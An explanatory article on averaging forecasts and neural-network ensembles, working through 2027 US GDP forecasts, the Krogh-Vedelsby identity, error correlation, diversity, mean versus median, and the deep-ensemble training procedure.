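# Averaging forecasts from several neural networks or models

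## Forecasts, errors and averages

Forecast combination means merging several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by averaging them. Economists have studied it since the late 1960s, and forecasters in retail, energy and epidemiology now use it too. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that almost 14 percent of the forecasting papers published in 2021 were about it. Machine-learning researchers developed the same method separately, around 1990, and their work uses the same algebra. They call the combined models an ensemble and each model a member.

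### Four forecasts of growth in 2027

Late in 2026 several institutions forecast how fast US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces, would grow in 2027. RSM (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, expected 2.7%. Bank of America expected 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *BofA Projects 3.4% Global Growth in 2027 as AI Spending Supports Demand* (2026). A Chinese news report, 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026), put the forecasts of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley between 1.9% and 2.5%, so JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley presumably made the 1.9% and 2.5% forecasts, though not necessarily in that order.

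That leaves four forecasts: 1.9%, 2.3%, 2.5% and 2.7%. Before combining them, a careful reader would check that they measure the same thing. "Growth in 2027" can mean growth from the whole of 2026 to the whole of 2027, or from the last quarter of 2026 to the last quarter of 2027, and the two can differ by several tenths of a percentage point. We assume here that all four forecasters use the same measure. The simple average, which gives every forecast the same weight, is 2.35%.

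### Errors and where they come from

A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome. Forecasters usually square it, which removes the sign and makes large errors count more. One error of a full point counts as much as four errors of half a point. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of these squares over many forecasts. The table gives the squared errors of the four forecasts for two invented outcomes, 2.2% and 3.0% growth.

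| Forecast | Squared error if growth is 2.2% | Squared error if growth is 3.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest bank, 1.9% | 0.09 | 1.21 |
| Bank of America, 2.3% | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Highest bank, 2.5% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| RSM, 2.7% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Mean of the four squared errors | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Simple average, 2.35% | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Part of an error can be systematic. If a bank's forecasts run 0.3 points too high on average over many years, that 0.3 is its bias, the part that remains when the random variation averages out. Variance measures how much a quantity, here a forecast or its error, varies around its own mean. A third part of the error comes from the outcome. Growth in 2027 will depend partly on events that no forecaster could have foreseen in December 2026. This unforecastable noise puts a lower limit on every forecaster's MSE, and averaging forecasts does not reduce that limit.

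How much averaging helps depends heavily on error correlation, the degree to which two forecasts err in the same direction at the same time. The four banks' forecasts for 2027 show how it can arise. 金融界 reported that the banks' economists tied their outlooks to business investment in AI, which they expected to slow gently. Bank of America's team warned that a sudden collapse in that investment would hit share prices, consumption and jobs together. All four forecasts would then probably be too high, and so would their average.

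Past errors can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce the growth rates of the last thirty years almost exactly and still fail to predict the next one. Forecasters therefore use out-of-sample tests, which score a model on outcomes they did not use to fit it or to set the weights. For example, an economist might fit a model on data up to 2015 and score it only on the years since.

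### Neural networks and repeated training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network that forecasts growth might take recent figures for employment, interest rates and investment as inputs. It multiplies the inputs by some of its parameters, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple curve, and repeats this over several layers until it produces one number. To train the network, a program starts with random parameter values, runs the network on past data, compares the outputs with the growth that followed, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the squared error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

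Many different settings of the parameters fit the past about equally well. A training run reaches one or another depending on its random starting values and the random order in which the program goes through the data. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs on the same data with different seeds can therefore fit past years almost equally well but forecast, say, 2.2% and 2.6% for 2027. If an economist trains ten networks of the same design with ten different seeds and averages their outputs, machine-learning researchers call the result a deep ensemble.

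For straight-line models, averaging the outputs gives the same forecast as averaging the parameters, but for neural networks the two generally give different forecasts. For example, swapping the two internal units of a small network leaves its forecasts unchanged. But averaging the parameters of the original and the swapped copy, position by position, makes the two units identical, so the resulting network can usually do less than either original. Perrone and Cooper (1992) rejected parameter averaging on related grounds in *When Networks Disagree*. Training can end in many different local minima, which are settings that no small change improves, and a point midway between two good settings may be a bad one. Their warning concerned networks trained from different random starting points.

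### Mean, median, or a single choice

The four growth forecasts can also be combined with a median or a trimmed mean instead of a simple average. The median is the middle value, or the mean of the middle two when the number of forecasts is even, and here it is 2.4%. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 2.3% and 2.5%, so the trimmed mean is also 2.4%. An extreme forecast affects the simple average more than the other two. If RSM had forecast 4.7%, the simple average would have risen to 2.85%, while the median and the trimmed mean would have stayed at 2.4%. This makes the combined forecast more accurate if the extreme forecast is a mistake, but less accurate if it is right.

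Published "consensus" figures differ in which of these rules they use. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) charts the median GDP forecast from that survey next to the mean from a Wall Street Journal survey. Wang and colleagues found little agreement among researchers on whether the mean or the median forecasts better. They cite work in favour of trimming when the individual forecasts are far apart.

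Choosing one forecast and discarding the rest differs from all these methods, but it can also be described with weights. A weight is the number by which a combination multiplies a forecast before adding the results. The simple average gives each of the four forecasts a weight of one quarter, while choosing RSM gives RSM a weight of one and the others zero. *A general procedure to combine estimators* (Lavancier and Rochet, 2014) treats selection as a special case of weighting.

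Statisticians long preferred to identify the process that generated the data and forecast from a single model of it. When the economists Paul Newbold and Clive Granger presented evidence for combining forecasts in 1974, several discussants objected that if adding a second forecast improved on a model, the model was wrong to begin with, as Clemen (1989) recounts in *Combining forecasts*. The objection is correct, but it leaves the forecaster with the job of finding the right model. Wang and colleagues doubt that this is possible for most real series, whose trends and seasonal patterns shift over time. A forecaster who combines forecasts doesn't need a correct model, as long as the available models capture different parts of the process.

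### Origins

In 1818, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered combining two estimates. One was a least-squares estimate (the ordinary mean is the simplest example), and the other was based on ranking the observations, as the median is. According to Clemen, Laplace derived a formula for the best combination but concluded that it was impractical because it required the distribution of the errors, which he did not know. Forecasters who try to compute the best weights still face a similar problem.

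The best-known early example of combining estimates is a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) reported a median guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb. Galton treated each guess as a vote and preferred the median because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

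Both numbers were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found a median of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb. The mean, which Galton gave only in a later letter, after a reader asked for it, was also 1,197 lb. So the mean had no error and the median was 11 lb too high. Trimming would have increased the error, since it moves the estimate from the mean towards the median.

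One ox is limited evidence for averaging. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If they were independent and centred on the truth, the mean of 787 of them would typically miss by only about 2 lb, so a near-perfect result is unsurprising. But averaging does not ensure that guesses centre on the truth. If most visitors had misjudged in the same direction how much weight an ox loses in dressing, averaging would not have reduced that bias.

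Forecast combination became a field of research with Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each to set the weights, and found that the combination could have a lower MSE than either original. Clemen also lists two slightly earlier contributions, D. J. Reid's work of 1968 and a 1967 comment by Victor Zarnowitz on how well the average of several forecasts of national product did. Bates and Granger seem not to have known about Galton's ox, which Wallis thinks they would very likely have cited if they had.

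In machine learning, Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon published *Neural Network Ensembles* in 1990, and Perrone and Cooper followed with a general theory of averaging networks. At the time, researchers usually trained many networks from different starting points, kept the one that did best on held-out data, and threw away the rest. Perrone and Cooper considered this wasteful. They derived weights of the same form that economists had been using for two decades, but cited no work on forecast combination.

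### Three claims about the average

People who recommend averaging may mean that the average beats the typical member, a member chosen in advance, or the member that turns out best. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Whatever the outcome, the squared error of the simple average can never be larger than the mean of the members' squared errors, and it is smaller whenever the members disagree. In the table, it is 0.02 against 0.11 in one case and 0.42 against 0.51 in the other. The average therefore does at least as well as a forecaster would expect to do by picking a member at random, but it can still do worse than most of the members. Suppose four forecasters predict growth of 2.4%, a fifth predicts 4.4%, and growth is 2.4%. The average forecast, 2.8%, has a squared error of 0.16 against a mean of 0.80 for the members, but it is less accurate than four of the five forecasts, which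 were exactly right.

In practice, the realistic alternative to averaging is choosing one member in advance, and the average is not guaranteed to beat that member. For two unbiased forecasters with uncorrelated errors, the simple average has a lower MSE than the better forecaster only if the worse one's MSE is less than three times as large. Using one forecaster alone is therefore better than simple averaging when a much better one can be reliably identified in advance.

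Perrone and Cooper tested this on images of digits and letters. For each network size, they trained ten networks from different random starts, then compared a weighted average of the ten, with more weight on the networks with smaller errors, with the single network that had scored best on held-out data. On fresh test images, the average did at least as well in every comparison. Because the average was weighted and the task was recognition, this result is only indirect evidence for simple averages of economic forecasts. In a further test, they added networks one at a time, and the gains levelled off after six or eight.

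The member that turns out best is much harder to beat, because nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. In the table, Bank of America beats the average if growth is 2.2%, and RSM beats it if growth is 3.0%. For a single outcome, the average can come closer than every member only when the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth. Galton's mean tied with the one card out of 787 that had the exact weight. Over many outcomes the average has a better chance, since the forecaster with the best overall record will not be the best every year. In a 1924 experiment by the psychologist Kate Gordon, people ranked objects by weight, and the averaged ranking was, by Clemen's account, at least as accurate as the best individual's.

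Perrone and Cooper claimed that their combination would be at least as good as any network in the set. This is true with the best possible weights, because one option is to put all the weight on a single network. But a simple average can be worse than the best network, and so can a combination whose weights are estimated from data, because, as Perrone and Cooper acknowledged, noise in the estimated error correlations can produce bad weights.

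## How much averaging reduces error

A few lines of algebra prove that a simple average always does at least as well as its typical member. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, write the result in a form that also gives the exact size of the gain.

### The Krogh-Vedelsby identity

Call the outcome y, each member's forecast fᵢ, and the simple average of the forecasts a. A member's error is the distance from the member to the average plus the distance from the average to the outcome:

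fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − a) + (a − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − a)² + (a − y)² + 2(fᵢ − a)(a − y)

Now take the mean over all members. In the last term, a − y is the same for everyone, and the distances fᵢ − a add up to zero because a is the mean of the forecasts. The last term therefore disappears, and rearranging what remains gives

(a − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − a)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' mean squared error minus their mean squared distance from the average. Krogh and Vedelsby called this mean squared distance the ambiguity, and it measures the spread of the forecasts. A mean of squares cannot be negative, so the average's squared error never exceeds the members' mean squared error. The identity also holds for unequal weights that sum to one, if every mean in it uses the same weights, but the guarantee then requires that no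 weight is negative.

Take three forecasts, 4, 5 and 9, whose average is 6. The table works through the identity for two possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 6 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors of the forecasts 4, 5 and 9 | 4, 1, 9 | 1, 4, 36 |
| Members' mean squared error | 4.67 | 13.67 |
| Spread around the average | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Squared error of the average | 0 | 9 |
| Squared error of the best member | 1 | 1 |

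The spread is the same in both columns because it does not depend on the outcome. Once the forecasts arrive, a forecaster can therefore calculate how much averaging will reduce the error, but not how much error will remain. The four forecasts of US growth in 2027 have a spread of about 0.09, so averaging will remove about 80% of the members' mean squared error if growth turns out to be 2.2%, but only 17% if it is 3.0%.

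The members' mean squared error also cannot be smaller than their spread, because the average's squared error cannot be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. They trained five networks to reproduce a simple step-shaped curve and added examples one at a time, each time choosing from 800 random inputs the one on which the networks disagreed most. These networks made clearly smaller errors than networks trained on random examples. A small spread does not imply a small error, however, because forecasters who agree closely can all be wrong.

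### What follows for the three claims

The identity proves the first claim, that the average is more accurate than the typical member, for every outcome and every set of forecasts. The average can still be less accurate than most members, as it is in the table when the outcome is 3.

The average beats a model chosen in advance exactly when the spread is larger than the members' mean MSE minus that model's MSE. This follows from the identity, and *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, 2021) states it as a corollary. Suppose that over twenty years a group of forecasters had a mean MSE of 1.0 and a mean spread of 0.3. Their average then had an MSE of 0.7 and beat every forecaster whose own MSE was above 0.7. To do as well by relying on one forecaster, an economist would have had to pick in advance someone whose MSE was at least 30% below the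 group's mean.

The identity does not guarantee that the average will beat the best member. In the right-hand column, the best member has a squared error of 1 and the average has 9. In *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, Chan and Pauwels (2015) prove that no weighted combination of the other models can have a lower expected MSE than the best model. But they assume that every other model's error is the best model's error plus an unrelated deviation, so the best model already contains everything useful in the others. This assumption fails for two equally good, unbiased forecasters with uncorrelated errors, whose average has half the MSE of either one.

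Short records make this last claim hard to check. Chan and Pauwels simulated a series from a known process and compared the best possible forecasts, which came from the process itself, with the simple average of two cruder models. When they scored only five outcomes, the average had the lower MSE more than 40% of the time. The difference was statistically significant in fewer than 4% of cases, and the average's apparent advantage shrank as they scored more outcomes. When an average beats its best member over only a few years, the result may well be due to luck.

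### Why the guarantee depends on the loss

People often explain the gain from averaging as cancellation. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) attributes the mean's advantage over a panel's average member to optimistic forecasts offsetting pessimistic ones. This explains the gain when the outcome is 6, but not when it is 3, because all three forecasts are then too high and no errors cancel. Averaging still lowers the squared error by 4.67 in that case, because squaring gives the one error of 6 a lot of weight and the average avoids an error that large.

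With absolute errors, which count a miss of 6 as six times a miss of 1, this second source of gain disappears. Suppose three members forecast 4, 5 and 9, which average to 6. If the outcome is 3, the members miss by 3 on average, and so does the average forecast. If the outcome is 6, the members miss by 2 on average and the average forecast is exact. So under absolute error, the average forecast never does worse than the members do on average, and it does better only when their forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome.

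Both results come from a property called convexity. A loss function, which assigns a penalty to each error, is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. With squared error, for example, two forecasts with errors of 1 and 5 have losses of 1 and 25. The midpoint of the line between those points is at 13, the average loss, but the average of the two forecasts has an error of 3 and a loss of 9. For any convex loss, the loss of the average forecast is at most the average of the individual losses, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The loss does not have to be symmetric. If a power company loses three times as much money from under-forecasting demand by a megawatt as from over-forecasting it by a megawatt, its loss is still convex, so the inequality still applies.

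The guarantee fails for a hit-or-miss loss. Suppose the loss is 0 if a forecast is within one point of the outcome and 1 otherwise. If the forecasts are again 4, 5 and 9 and the outcome is 4.5, two members hit and one misses, so their mean loss is 0.33. Their average, 6, misses and has a loss of 1. This loss jumps from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 however large the error, so averaging can move a forecast out of the range where its loss is 0.

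The same problem arises when models choose between categories and the ensemble takes a majority vote. If three models are each right 40% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 35% of the time. Majority voting helps independent models when each is right more than half the time. Ortega and colleagues could prove only a loose limit for voting: its error rate is at most four times the difference between the members' mean error rate and a term for their diversity.

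Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved that when predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the gain from combining models always depends on the correct answers, whatever the combining rule. You therefore cannot calculate it from the models' disagreement alone, as you can with squared error. They also point out that researchers often cite Krogh and Vedelsby's result to explain why all ensembles work, although it covers only squared error and the arithmetic mean.

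### Correlated errors and the floor

The identity describes forecasts that have already been made. To judge in advance how accurate an average will be over many forecasts, a forecaster needs to know how large the models' errors usually are and how strongly they are correlated.

Suppose M forecasters are all unbiased, their errors all have variance s², and the error correlation between any two of them is r. The covariance of two errors, which is the average of their product when both have mean zero, is then rs². The variance of the sum of the M errors contains M variances of s² each and M(M − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing the sum by M to get the average divides the variance by M²:

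[M·s² + M(M − 1)·r·s²] / M² = s²(r + (1 − r)/M)

When r is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance rs² and a part specific to its model with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging divides the variance of the model-specific parts by M but leaves the shared part unchanged. The table gives the error variance of the average as a fraction of s².

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
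|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With ten members, the average has 0.28 of a single forecaster's error variance if the correlation r is 0.2, and 0.82 of it if r is 0.8. The typical error, measured as the square root of the variance, falls by about 47% and 9% respectively. The bottom row shows the limit that the variance approaches as members are added. Even an unlimited number of forecasters is equivalent to only five with independent errors when r is 0.2, and to 1.25 when r is 0.8.

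*Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* describes the same lower limit on error for linear models. The part of the variance due to individual models shrinks in proportion to the number of models, but the part due to covariance between them remains. The covariance part disappears only if each model has its own independent data set, which economic forecasters cannot get because there is only one history of US growth. Their errors also include the same unforecastable noise in the outcome, which is partly why professional forecasters' errors tend to be highly correlated.

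Negative correlations between errors would reduce the average's error even more, but the correlations in a large group cannot all be strongly negative. Two forecasters' errors could in principle have a correlation of −1 and cancel perfectly. If every pair among ten forecasters has the same correlation, it cannot be lower than about −0.11, because a lower value would make the variance of their average error negative.

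### Adding bias to the account

The formula assumes unbiased forecasters who are equally accurate. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived a more general expression, which Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, state for the simple average. Leaving out the noise in the outcome, it is

expected squared error = (mean bias)² + (mean variance)/M + (1 − 1/M) × (mean covariance)

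The mean bias is the average of the members' signed biases, so biases of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel. The variances and covariances here describe how the forecasts vary around their expected values, for example across different training samples. Unforecastable noise is therefore a separate term, whereas the previous formula included it in the errors, which raised r. If all the biases are zero and the variances and correlations are equal, the two formulas have the same form.

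Suppose five models each have a bias of 0.3, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with each of the others. One model alone has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. The average of the five has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.69. As more such models are added, the error approaches 0.59, the sum of the squared bias (0.09) and the covariance (0.5). If some of the models instead had a bias of −0.3 and the biases averaged to zero, the 0.09 would disappear too.

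Krogh and Vedelsby's identity also applies to bias. The squared bias of the average equals the members' mean squared bias minus the spread of their biases. Wood and colleagues call this spread "disparity" and point out that it is zero for models of the same family, such as neural networks of one design trained in the same way, because they all have the same expected forecast. Averaging such models lowers variance but doesn't change their bias. Models of different families can have different biases, and their average can then have less bias than its members typically do.

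The decomposition was new to machine learning, but Brown and colleagues note that the economist Harry Markowitz had published an equivalent in 1952 in his work on investment portfolios. An investor who buys shares in many companies reduces the risks specific to each one but still bears the risk that the whole market falls, just as a forecaster who averages many forecasts is left with the errors they share.

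### Is diversity good in itself?

In the identity, the spread is subtracted from the members' mean squared error, so more spread reduces the ensemble's error if the members' own errors do not increase. Krogh and Vedelsby stated this condition just before they wrote "We want the networks to disagree!" People who repeat the advice often leave the condition out, which wrongly suggests that an ensemble should have as much spread as possible.

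Making a group of forecasters more diverse can make its average forecast worse if the members' mean squared error rises by more than their spread. Suppose we add an independent random number with mean zero and variance 1 to each of ten forecasts. The expected spread rises by 0.9 and the members' expected mean squared error rises by 1.0, so the expected squared error of their average rises by the difference, 0.1.

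Brown and colleagues explain this in general terms by working out how the two parts of the identity depend on bias, variance and covariance. The members' mean variance plus the spread of their expected forecasts appears in both parts. Anything that increases this sum raises the members' mean error and their diversity by the same amount, so the two increases cancel. The average's error falls only if its bias, or the sum of the variance and covariance terms, gets smaller.

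In their own experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks on 200 examples of the step-shaped curve, holding back a different set of examples from each so that the networks would disagree more. This also left each network with less to learn from. When they held back 40 examples per network, the average's error was about the same as when they held back none. They reported that in other set-ups, holding examples back sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

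Wood and colleagues turned this trade-off into a general theory. For squared error and several other losses, with a combining rule that depends on the loss, they proved that

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

In this formula, "bias" means the squared bias when the loss is squared error, and diversity is the expected spread of the members' forecasts around the ensemble's forecast. More diversity reduces the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed, as they do when one adds members of the same kind. Wood and colleagues forecast Californian house prices by averaging growing numbers of regression trees, models that predict a number through a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained each tree on a random resample of the data, a method called bagging. As the number of trees grew, average bias and average variance stayed level, so the whole improvement came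 from diversity.

But changing the members themselves changes all three terms. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small networks (20 internal units each) with ensembles of larger ones (100 each). The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because each was much more accurate. When they kept the number of bagged trees at ten and varied the depth of the trees, diversity accounted for about 59% of the variation in the ensemble's gain over its members, compared with more than 99% when only the number of trees changed.

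Less accurate models can still be worth including in an average if their errors are different enough. In the housing data, a single tree of limited depth had an MSE of 0.47, and thirty such trees with bagging had 0.35. Thirty bagged trees of unlimited depth had 0.30. A random forest, which adds more randomness by restricting the splits available to each tree, had 0.28, although its trees had the highest average variance. Averaging removed almost all of that variance. The remaining error was mostly bias, which adding more similar trees could not have reduced.

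The correlation formula shows when less accurate but less correlated forecasters produce a better average. Suppose one group of forecasters has an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, while a second has a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.4. Averaging two forecasters gives a variance of 0.90 in the first group and 1.05 in the second. Averaging ten gives 0.82 and 0.69. The second group is better from four members on. Wood and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the digit images, where random forests did worse than bagged trees in small ensembles but better in larger ones.

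Brown and colleagues treated the amount of diversity in an ensemble as something to tune. They studied a method that trains all the networks together, using a training objective that includes a reward for each network's difference from the ensemble's average. The networks train independently if this reward has no weight, and as if they were one large network if it has full weight. The method did significantly better than independent training when the weight was set between these extremes according to their guidance.

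### How many forecasts are enough

Under the correlation formula, averaging M members reduces the error variance by (1 − r)(1 − 1/M)s². The largest reduction possible with any number of members is (1 − r)s², so M members achieve a share of 1 − 1/M of it, whatever the correlation. Two members achieve half of the possible reduction, three achieve two-thirds, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%.

Early studies of human forecasters fit this pattern, although they seem to disagree. Clemen reports that Robin Hogarth concluded in 1978 that one should consult between six and twenty forecasters, and more of them the more they differ. In the same year, Robert Libby and Roger Blashfield found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three. By the formula, two or three forecasts give half to two-thirds of the possible gain, while six to twenty give 83% to 95%. The formula also supports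 consulting more forecasters when they differ more, because the gain remaining after M forecasts, (1 − r)s²/M, is larger when their errors have less in common.

The most detailed early figures come from Ashton and Ashton's *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts* (1985). They asked 13 executives, managers and sales staff at Time, Inc. to forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year. Each person made 42 forecasts, three for every year from 1965 to 1978, using real sales data from the first, second or third quarter. The cases came in random order without dates, so nobody could use knowledge of a particular year. They then averaged the forecasts of every possible group of two people, every group of three, and so on up to all 13. The table compares their results with those the formula implies, with each gain shown as a percentage of the gain from averaging all 13 people's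 forecasts.

| People in the average | Mean absolute error | Share of the 13-person gain | Share implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8.89% | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 8.23% | 69% | 72% |
| 5 | 7.69% | 85% | 87% |
| 8 | 7.38% | 94% | 95% |
| 13 | 7.19% | 100% | 100% |

We learn little about the staff of Time, Inc. from the close match. If Ashton and Ashton had scored squared errors, the last two columns would have agreed exactly for any panel, however unequal its members, because averaging over all possible groups removes the effect of differences between individuals. The shape of the curve therefore follows from arithmetic. Their finding about these 13 people is the total drop in error, which was about a third.

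Their figures also test the three claims. The average of all 13 forecasters was clearly more accurate than the typical individual and beat about three-quarters of the individuals. It was much less accurate than the best one, whose error was 3.85%. The worst person's error was 20.24%, so a manager who picked one forecaster at random took a considerable risk. Averaging reduced that risk faster than it reduced the typical error. Even the worst group of eight had an error of 10.40%, slightly lower than the average individual's.

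Adding forecasters helps less when the new ones are worse than those already in the group. The best pair in the panel had an error of 3.79% and the best group of four had 3.65%, but the best group of eight had 4.73% because it had to include weaker forecasters. Chan and Pauwels conclude that the MSE of a simple average falls as the number of models grows, but this requires the added models to be about as good as the others.

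How accurate an additional forecaster must be to improve an average depends on how correlated the forecasters' errors are. Suppose a sixth forecaster is added to five that are unbiased and equally accurate. If all their errors are uncorrelated, the sixth improves the average as long as its MSE is less than 2.2 times that of the others. If the correlation between every pair is 0.8, the limit is only about 1.05 times. When forecasters make mostly the same errors, adding another helps so little that the average can get worse if the new one is even slightly less accurate.

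### When a median or trimmed mean is safer

The squared-error results so far apply to the mean forecast and do not carry over to the median. If the outcome in the earlier example is 9, the median forecast of 5 has a squared error of 16, which is worse than the members' average squared error of 13.67. The mean forecast of 6 has a squared error of 9. The median also does worse than the members on absolute error, missing by 4 while they miss by 3 on average. Using the median protects against extreme forecasts, but it does not guarantee an error no larger than the members' average.

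That protection is most valuable when an extreme forecast is likely to be a mistake, such as a typing error or the output of a neural network that failed to reach a good solution in training. Some training runs failed in Krogh and Vedelsby's experiments, and they kept only ensembles in which at least four of the five networks had trained successfully. A median or a trimmed mean would limit the damage from one failed run even if nobody noticed it. So would a winsorized mean, which replaces the most extreme forecasts with the nearest remaining ones.

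Whether the mean or the median is more accurate depends on how the errors are distributed. If the parts of the errors that members don't share follow a normal distribution, the median of a large group has a variance about 57% higher than the mean's. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the median can be more accurate. This comparison covers only the unshared parts, because no way of combining forecasts removes an error that all of them contain. With ten members and a correlation of 0.8, the unshared parts contribute just 0.02s² to the variance of the mean. Using the median would then add only about 0.01s² even with normal errors, a small increase in return for protection against a mistyped number or a failed training run. At a correlation of zero, none of the error is shared, so the increase is much larger relative to the error that remains.

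This may help explain why comparisons on real forecasts have not settled whether the mean or the median is more accurate. According to Wang and colleagues, Stephen McNees found no significant difference between them in 1992, James Stock and Mark Watson's 2004 results favoured the mean, and Carson Agnew's 1985 results favoured the median. When errors are highly correlated and no single forecast contains a gross mistake, the mean and median are nearly the same, so it would take a long record to show which is more accurate.

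## Training runs of one neural network

The members of a deep ensemble have the same design and learn from the same data, so they share many of their errors. Averaging removes only the part of the error that changes from run to run.

### What differs between runs

Runs with different random seeds differ in their starting parameters and in the order of the training examples, which the program processes in small batches. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen internal units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. The seed also determines which units are switched off.

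Two runs with the same seed can still differ slightly. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, repeated training with identical starting parameters and batches. On graphics processors (GPUs) the repeated runs did not make exactly the same predictions, while on Google's TPU chips they always did. Rounding usually causes such differences. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits of the total, and thousands of training steps can magnify the change.

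Fort and colleagues also changed the starting parameters and the data order separately. Either change made the networks' predictions differ, but the starting parameters mattered more. A forecaster may not need to vary both, because Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that when they averaged small language models, varying either one alone gave most of the benefit.

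### Seed variance and data variance

Suppose an economist could draw many alternative histories of the US economy from the same underlying process and train many networks on each. Networks trained on one history make different forecasts because of their seeds. The variance of these forecasts around their mean, averaged over all the histories, is the seed variance. The mean forecast also differs from one history to another, and the variance of these means is the data variance. By a standard result, the law of total variance, the two add up to the variance of a single network's forecast f:

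Var(f) = E[Var(f | data)] + Var(E[f | data])

Here E[Var(f | data)] is the seed variance and Var(E[f | data]) is the data variance. If the economist averages M networks trained on the same history with independent seeds, the seed variance falls to one M-th of its size. The mean forecast for that history stays where it was, so the data variance does not change, and neither does the bias or the noise in the outcome:

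expected squared error = noise + squared bias + data variance + (seed variance)/M

The table gives an example with noise of 4, a squared bias of 1, a data variance of 2 and a seed variance of 3.

| Networks averaged | Noise | Squared bias | Data variance | Remaining seed variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
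| No limit | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Averaging can reduce the error by at most 3 out of 10, and five networks achieve 80% of that reduction. The correlation formula gives the same answer. The errors of any two runs each have a variance of 9, of which they share 6 (the noise and the data variance), so their correlation is two-thirds.

An economist can estimate the seed variance by retraining the network and measuring how much the forecasts differ. In the example, five forecasts have an expected spread of 2.4, which equals the drop in MSE from 10 to 7.6. The data variance is harder to estimate because there is only one history to train on. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) describes a partial solution that simulates new outcomes for the same inputs and repeats part of each network's training on them. In a test with 50 networks, the separate estimates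 for random outcomes and random training added up to within about 10% of the true total.

Image data is plentiful enough that Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) could measure both seed variance and data variance in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. For each network size, they trained 100 networks, one for each combination of ten training sets and ten seeds. Once the networks were large enough to fit the training data easily, making them wider reduced the seed variance, while the data variance rose slowly and then levelled off. Averaging over seeds should therefore help small networks more than very wide ones, which have less seed variance to remove.

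### The deep-ensemble procedure

Earlier researchers had averaged networks mostly to improve accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, also wanted the networks to estimate how uncertain their predictions are. Their procedure for forecasting a number has six steps.

1. Give each network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², so that it forecasts a normal distribution instead of a single number.
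2. Train it with a proper scoring rule, which is a score that a forecaster optimises on average by stating the true probabilities. For a normal distribution and an outcome y, they minimise ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). A small σ² makes errors costly, and a large σ² is costly in itself.
3. Draw separate random starting parameters for M networks. They recommend five.
4. Train each network on the whole data set, shuffled in its own random order. The networks do not interact, so they can all train at the same time on different machines.
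5. As an option, which Fort and colleagues left out, add adversarial examples during training. These are copies of the inputs, each shifted by about 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss.
6. Combine the networks with equal weights. The combined mean is the average of the means, and the combined variance is the average of the variances plus the spread of the means.

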